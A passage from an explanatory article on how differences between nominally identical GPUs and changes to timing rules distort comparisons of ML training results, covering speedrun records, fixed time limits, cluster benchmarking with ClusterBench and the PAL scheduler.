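That gain is only 0.7%, which is less than the typical difference between two nominally identical GPUs. It is convincing only if the old and new versions ran on the same machine or on many machines. Changes to the timing rules can have an even larger effect. In early 2025, the organisers re-timed one record under updated rules, and it rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, or by 3.8 seconds. The previous record had been 2.992 minutes under the old rules, so comparing it with the re-timed figure would make the newer record look slower.

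*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* notes that the contest's improvements range from new algorithms to code written for particular hardware. A record time alone therefore doesn't show whether an idea would help on another GPU.

### Fixed time limits: faster hardware buys a better score

Some experiments stop training after a fixed time and compare the scores. If one GPU takes 8% longer per step than another, it completes 7.4% fewer steps in the same time, so the model will usually score worse. When seeds run on different GPUs, the standard deviation across seeds also includes differences between the GPUs.

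The effect is greater if the limit interrupts a planned learning-rate schedule. Many training methods lower the learning rate towards the end, which often improves the score considerably. A run that stops before this phase can do much worse than one that barely completes it.

Contests make run times comparable by specifying the hardware. Record submissions to OpenAI's 2026 Parameter Golf contest are allowed ten minutes for training and another ten for evaluation, both on eight H100 GPUs of the same type. Individual GPUs still differ in speed, so participants need to finish comfortably within the limit.

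LACE shows how complicated a time limit becomes when a cluster's machines differ in speed. Each LACE run tried 100 candidate programs, however long that took, and each competing system then got the same amount of time. Competitors therefore got more time if LACE ran on a slow machine, but could do less in that time if they ran on slow machines themselves.

Kitharidis and colleagues averaged over five repetitions on each of 68 tasks, which should remove much of the random variation between machines but would not remove the effect of a consistent difference in the hardware each system received. LACE was ahead of AutoGluon, one of its competitors, on 33 tasks and behind on 35, so even a modest hardware advantage could have changed which system won more tasks.

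Researchers can avoid most of the distortion from shared hardware by converting the time limit into a step limit. They measure how many steps each method completes within the time limit on one reserved GPU, then train every seed of that method for that many steps on any available GPU. The comparison still reflects how long each method's steps take, but a slow GPU no longer lowers the score.

### What cluster operators can do

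Operators can test every machine regularly and share the results. Ujeniya and colleagues built ClusterBench for this purpose. Every two weeks, it runs the same programs on each processor and GPU for at least ten minutes and records speed, temperature, power and clock frequency. Because the test programs never change, a sudden drop in speed points to a software update or a hardware problem.

In tests on three clusters over more than a year, repeated results for the same component varied by less than 1%, while components of the same type differed by up to 5% within the middle 90% of results. A researcher with access to the test records could check whether one method had run mostly on slow GPUs.

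The records also show why it helps to compare results within each machine. Two machines with the same processors each ran faster at higher clock frequencies. But when Ujeniya and colleagues combined the data from both, higher frequencies appeared to go with lower speed, because the machines differed in other ways.

Schedulers can also use such measurements. *PAL* (Jain, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheduler that compares each GPU with the cluster's median GPU. It gives each GPU a separate score for each of three classes of job, ranging from compute-heavy to memory-bound. A score of 1.5 means that a job of that class takes 50% longer on that GPU than on the median one.

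PAL also accounts for the slowdown from spreading a job across machines. If spreading a job makes it take 1.5 times as long, four fast GPUs with a score of 0.89 on different machines have an adjusted score of 0.89 × 1.5 = 1.34. That is worse than four slightly slow GPUs with a score of 1.06 on one machine, but better than using a machine whose slowest GPU has a score of 2.55.

On a real cluster with 64 GPUs, PAL reduced the average job completion time from 1.76 hours under an existing scheduler to 1.35 hours. In simulations, the average reduction was 42%. These times include waiting in the queue, so part of the benefit comes from earlier jobs finishing sooner and freeing their GPUs.

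The measurements need regular updates. On one machine in the real test, compute-heavy jobs slowed down about eight times as much as PAL's stored scores predicted. Jain and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements periodically or updating them while jobs run.

A scheduler like PAL makes the cluster more productive, but it can make run times harder to compare. It gives the fastest GPUs to compute-intensive jobs, so two methods in different classes may consistently get different GPUs. It can also move a job to better GPUs partway through. Researchers comparing methods on such a cluster should reserve specific GPUs for the timed runs.
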